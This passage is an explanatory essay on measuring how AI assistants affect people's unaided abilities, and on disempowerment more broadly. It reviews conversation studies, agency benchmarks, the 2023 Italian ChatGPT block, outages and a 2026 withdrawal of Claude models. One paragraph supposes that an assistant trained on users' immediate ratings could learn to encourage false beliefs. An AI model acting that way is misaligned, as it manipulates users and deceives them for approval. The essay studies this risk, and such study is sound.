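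In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from about a week in December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a person holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for these outcomes. For example, a conversation has potential for distorted action if the user hands over personal decisions and the assistant supplies complete scripts for them.

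A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The first step also removed about one in ten of the conversations that should have received a moderate or severe rating.

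Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and the other two forms were rarer. The researchers also found signs that people had already acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had sent messages they regretted in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because people may never return to tell the assistant about their regrets. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

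Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend by applying the same method to over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics can't explain the whole increase. But the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. For instance, as models made fewer obvious mistakes, complaints about mistakes may have become a smaller part of the sample.

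Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average. Ratings were also above average when people had come to believe something false, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values, often with regret. An assistant trained on immediate ratings could therefore learn to encourage false beliefs, since the people who hold them don't notice that they are false.

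None of this measures lost ability. Sharma and colleagues write that their concept concerns "outcomes, not capacities", and that losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off by their definition. A lost skill matters only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. The person who forgot a language and gets good letters from the assistant would not count as disempowered, although their unaided power has fallen by 1 bit. The polyglot has lost no ability, but would count as disempowered after sending an assistant-written farewell letter that misrepresented their feelings.

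The method also leaves out much of the work where people might lose skills. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and the first step removed the purely technical ones before the larger model rated the rest. The low rate for software is therefore not evidence that programmers are keeping their skills.

A separate rating for reliance comes closer to measuring dependence. It is moderate if the user has difficulty functioning without AI and severe if they can't function without it. Sharma and colleagues summarised 3,850 conversations rated moderate or severe. In about a quarter, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected, and in most of the rest the user had only partial support. This is useful evidence about substitutes, but it depends on what users disclose. A user who says they can't get through the day without the assistant might in fact manage,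 and users have no reason to mention that they have gradually forgotten how to write a letter.

Trials that follow the same people over time have a similar limitation if they rely on self-reports. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a randomised trial that looked at dependence and loneliness among 981 people who used different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. Such a trial would test unaided ability if participants also did a task without ChatGPT at the beginning and end.

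### Testing the assistant instead of the person

Researchers can also test whether assistants behave in ways that should help people keep their abilities. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 3,000 user messages, sent them to 25 models, and had another model score the replies. The messages tested six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, respecting the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and declining to act as a partner or a professional adviser.

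In one of the learning tests, a statistics student asks why a figure keeps falling and wants to work through the problem without a direct explanation. A reply starts with 10 points and loses 7 for giving the answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions. The average score for encouraging learning was 33.5%, and the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 62%. Models typically explained every step and then gave the answer.

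That is a poor result, because these simulated students had asked for guidance. But the test covers only people who say they want to learn, and most of the risk of deskilling may come from people who just want the work done. Each conversation also lasted one turn and involved no real student, so the test couldn't measure whether anyone learned. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, though newer models don't always score higher. For example, the Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for keeping social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

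People also disagree about which replies support a user's agency. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to rate some of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, individuals' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, while the model's agreement with the human average was 0.58. The researchers advise developers not to treat the scores as a target.

*HAS-Bench* (2026) varies how much a person takes part in an AI agent's work. In one setting, the agent works alone and isn't told of anyone it could ask. In another, it can request clarification, feedback or approval. In a third, the person also steps in unprompted and has stricter control. Comparing these settings can show what the person adds to the agent, but to measure the person's unaided power, researchers would have to test the person without the agent.

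### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and the service returned four weeks later. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used data on 88,022 people to compare the public work of Italian developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with that of developers in France and Portugal.

Italian developers' output fell by 6.4% during the block, with an error range of about 2% to 10%. The fall was 7.9% in the first week, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth, so there is no clear sign that people gradually adapted. Output returned to its earlier level after the block. The 6.4% average includes developers who had never used ChatGPT. If only a quarter of all the developers had been using it, the loss among those users would have been about 26%.

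The French and Portuguese developers still had ChatGPT, so the comparison estimates what the Italians immediately lost. That loss corresponds to mediated power, although output is an imperfect measure of power, because a developer who finishes less in a month may still be able to do everything they could before. The comparison can't show a lasting effect, because that would require comparing them with developers who had never had ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so developers had had little time to lose skills by using it.

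Bonabi and colleagues also report an 8.4% fall in "skill acquisition", but this result passes only a lenient statistical test. They counted a skill as acquired when a developer used a programming language for the first time. A developer who asked ChatGPT to write a program in an unfamiliar language would therefore count as having learned the language.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) reached a different conclusion in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which studied the first four working days of the block. They found no general fall in experienced developers' output, only a small decline in routine tasks such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers did more and better work without ChatGPT, and were about 10% more likely to show any output on the first two working days. Bonabi and colleagues, by contrast, found that access mainly raised the productivity of novices.

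The difference in timing may explain part of this conflict, since a few days is a short time to judge a software project. ChatGPT was also much less reliable then. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong, so beginners may have saved time by not having to deal with its errors. The estimates also depend on the method used. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version that the later paper replaces, used a smaller sample of professional developers and reported that output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered.

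During the block, Italians could still use GitHub's coding assistant, the newly launched chatbots Claude and Bard, and ChatGPT itself through software that hid their location. Kreitmeir and Raschky found some evidence that the use of such software rose. Bonabi and colleagues argue that switching tools and evading the block had little effect on their results. But if some people did find a substitute, 6.4% is the loss that remained afterwards, and a failure of all these tools at once could have caused a larger loss.

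*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during the block, Italian companies with more exposure to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by around 9%. It also found that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who followed the same companies. The analyst comparison is closer to a measure of mediated power, since the 9% figure describes market performance rather than what employees could do.

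### Outages of a few hours

Outages take an assistant away without warning and leave users little time to find another. Singapore Management University reports that Professor Lin's team found stock trading fell by roughly 10% of its average level during ChatGPT outages, and by more for companies that had just released news. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* measured private investors' trading in five-minute intervals and found that volume fell by 5.6% during outages and the number of trades by 6.3%.

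These results suggest that some investors use ChatGPT when deciding what to trade and don't immediately replace it when it's unavailable. The investors may still have been able to decide alone, and many may have chosen to wait until it was back. Waiting costs investors more when prices are reacting to news, which fits the larger fall for companies that had just released news.

### Nineteen days without two Claude models

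On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Access returned on 1 July, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

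Most users had little time to become dependent on Fable 5. Anthropic had released it widely only that week, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic had always limited Mythos 5 to a small group. Users could also turn to other companies' models. Anthropic argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same security flaws that had worried the government, which suggests a close substitute existed for at least that task. Most people's immediate loss was probably the difference between a very new model and the next best one.

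The episode is more informative about who can remove a person's power. The order came as a letter, without public consultation or a published legal basis, and Rozenshtein calls it "standardless". Users' access therefore depended on officials' discretion as well as on Anthropic, which is a form of favour-dependence.

Officials also decided who got access back first. In the first week, some early testers of Mythos, including Dragos and Cisco, kept a preview version while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. About two weeks after the order, the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Two organisations with equally skilled staff could therefore have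 had very different amounts of power during those weeks.

A government can also restrict the substitutes. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. A test of dependence should therefore remove everything that one government could withdraw, including products from competing companies.

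People who want to plan for another withdrawal have little information. In October 2026 the administration still hadn't published its framework for advanced models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

### Which kinds of reliance developers accept

People may reasonably want to depend on an assistant for some things, and developers have written rules about when their models should allow this. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows people to rely on Claude for work they can't do themselves, such as a coding project. Under it, Claude should consider whether they would endorse this reliance "on reflection", since some people who ask for code want to learn programming and others don't, and whether the dependence is against their long-term interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional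 support, Claude can provide it while helping them find support elsewhere.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec focuses more on emotional reliance. It discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, and neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch this rule off. Instructions matter more when a skill is at stake. In one example, a business sets up the model as a mathematics tutor that gives only hints, and the model still gives only hints when a student asks for the solution.

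Anthropic's rule therefore gives a lot of weight to a person's considered wishes, although Claude's view of the person's interests can weigh against those wishes. Under OpenAI's rule, those wishes don't settle the question of emotional reliance, and the tutor follows the instructions of the business that set it up. The student may still have wanted a strict tutor when they signed up. If so, the hints serve their considered wish better than the solution would.

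Both companies have the problem that an assistant usually has a person's request and perhaps a rating, but not what the person would think after reflection. Sharma's data show how much approval ratings can differ from that later judgment. People also can't reflect on a loss they haven't noticed. A programmer who learned that they could now do a third less without AI might decide to practise more, or might not mind, but neither company's rule depends on anyone measuring the loss.

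### Output with AI and ability without it

Figures about AI at work often describe what people and AI produce together. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). This measures how much the company delegates. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month and its assistant writes 90 of them. Without the assistant, the engineers might manage 70 changes a month or only 10, but the published share would be 90% either way.

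Anthropic's experiment with the Trio library tested programmers without AI, but a quiz on one unfamiliar library can't show what the company's own engineers could do without Claude. The Polish colonoscopy centres came closer to reporting unaided ability at work, because they had records of examinations done without AI.

A company introducing an assistant could collect such records deliberately. It could test all its staff without the assistant, choose at random which teams receive it first, and test everyone again six months later. People would keep their other tools during the tests. Suppose there are ten kinds of task, and each person can do a given kind either reliably or not at all.

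| After six months | Kinds of task the person can do | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Users, with the assistant | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Users, without the assistant | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Colleagues who are still waiting for it | 6 | 2.58 bits |

The assistant mediates 0.85 bits of the users' power, and its lasting effect is −0.26 bits. The users may have started out able to do six kinds of task and lost one, or started with five and missed one that their colleagues learned. The first round of tests would show which happened. The comparison would be less reliable if the waiting teams used another company's assistant in the meantime.

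Because a short test can't show how well people would cope with a long interruption, the company could switch the assistant off for an hour in some teams and two weeks in others, and record what people used instead and how long they took to change over. It could also run a drill that removes every AI product a single supplier or government could withdraw. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in surgery, staff could do the drill in a simulator.

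Regular checks of two days without the assistant each quarter would take up only about 3% of working time. Trust is the harder problem, because employees who expect their employer to use the scores against them may rehearse for the test or avoid it. An outside body could run the tests, publish only group averages, and give each person their own results so they can choose which skills to keep practising.
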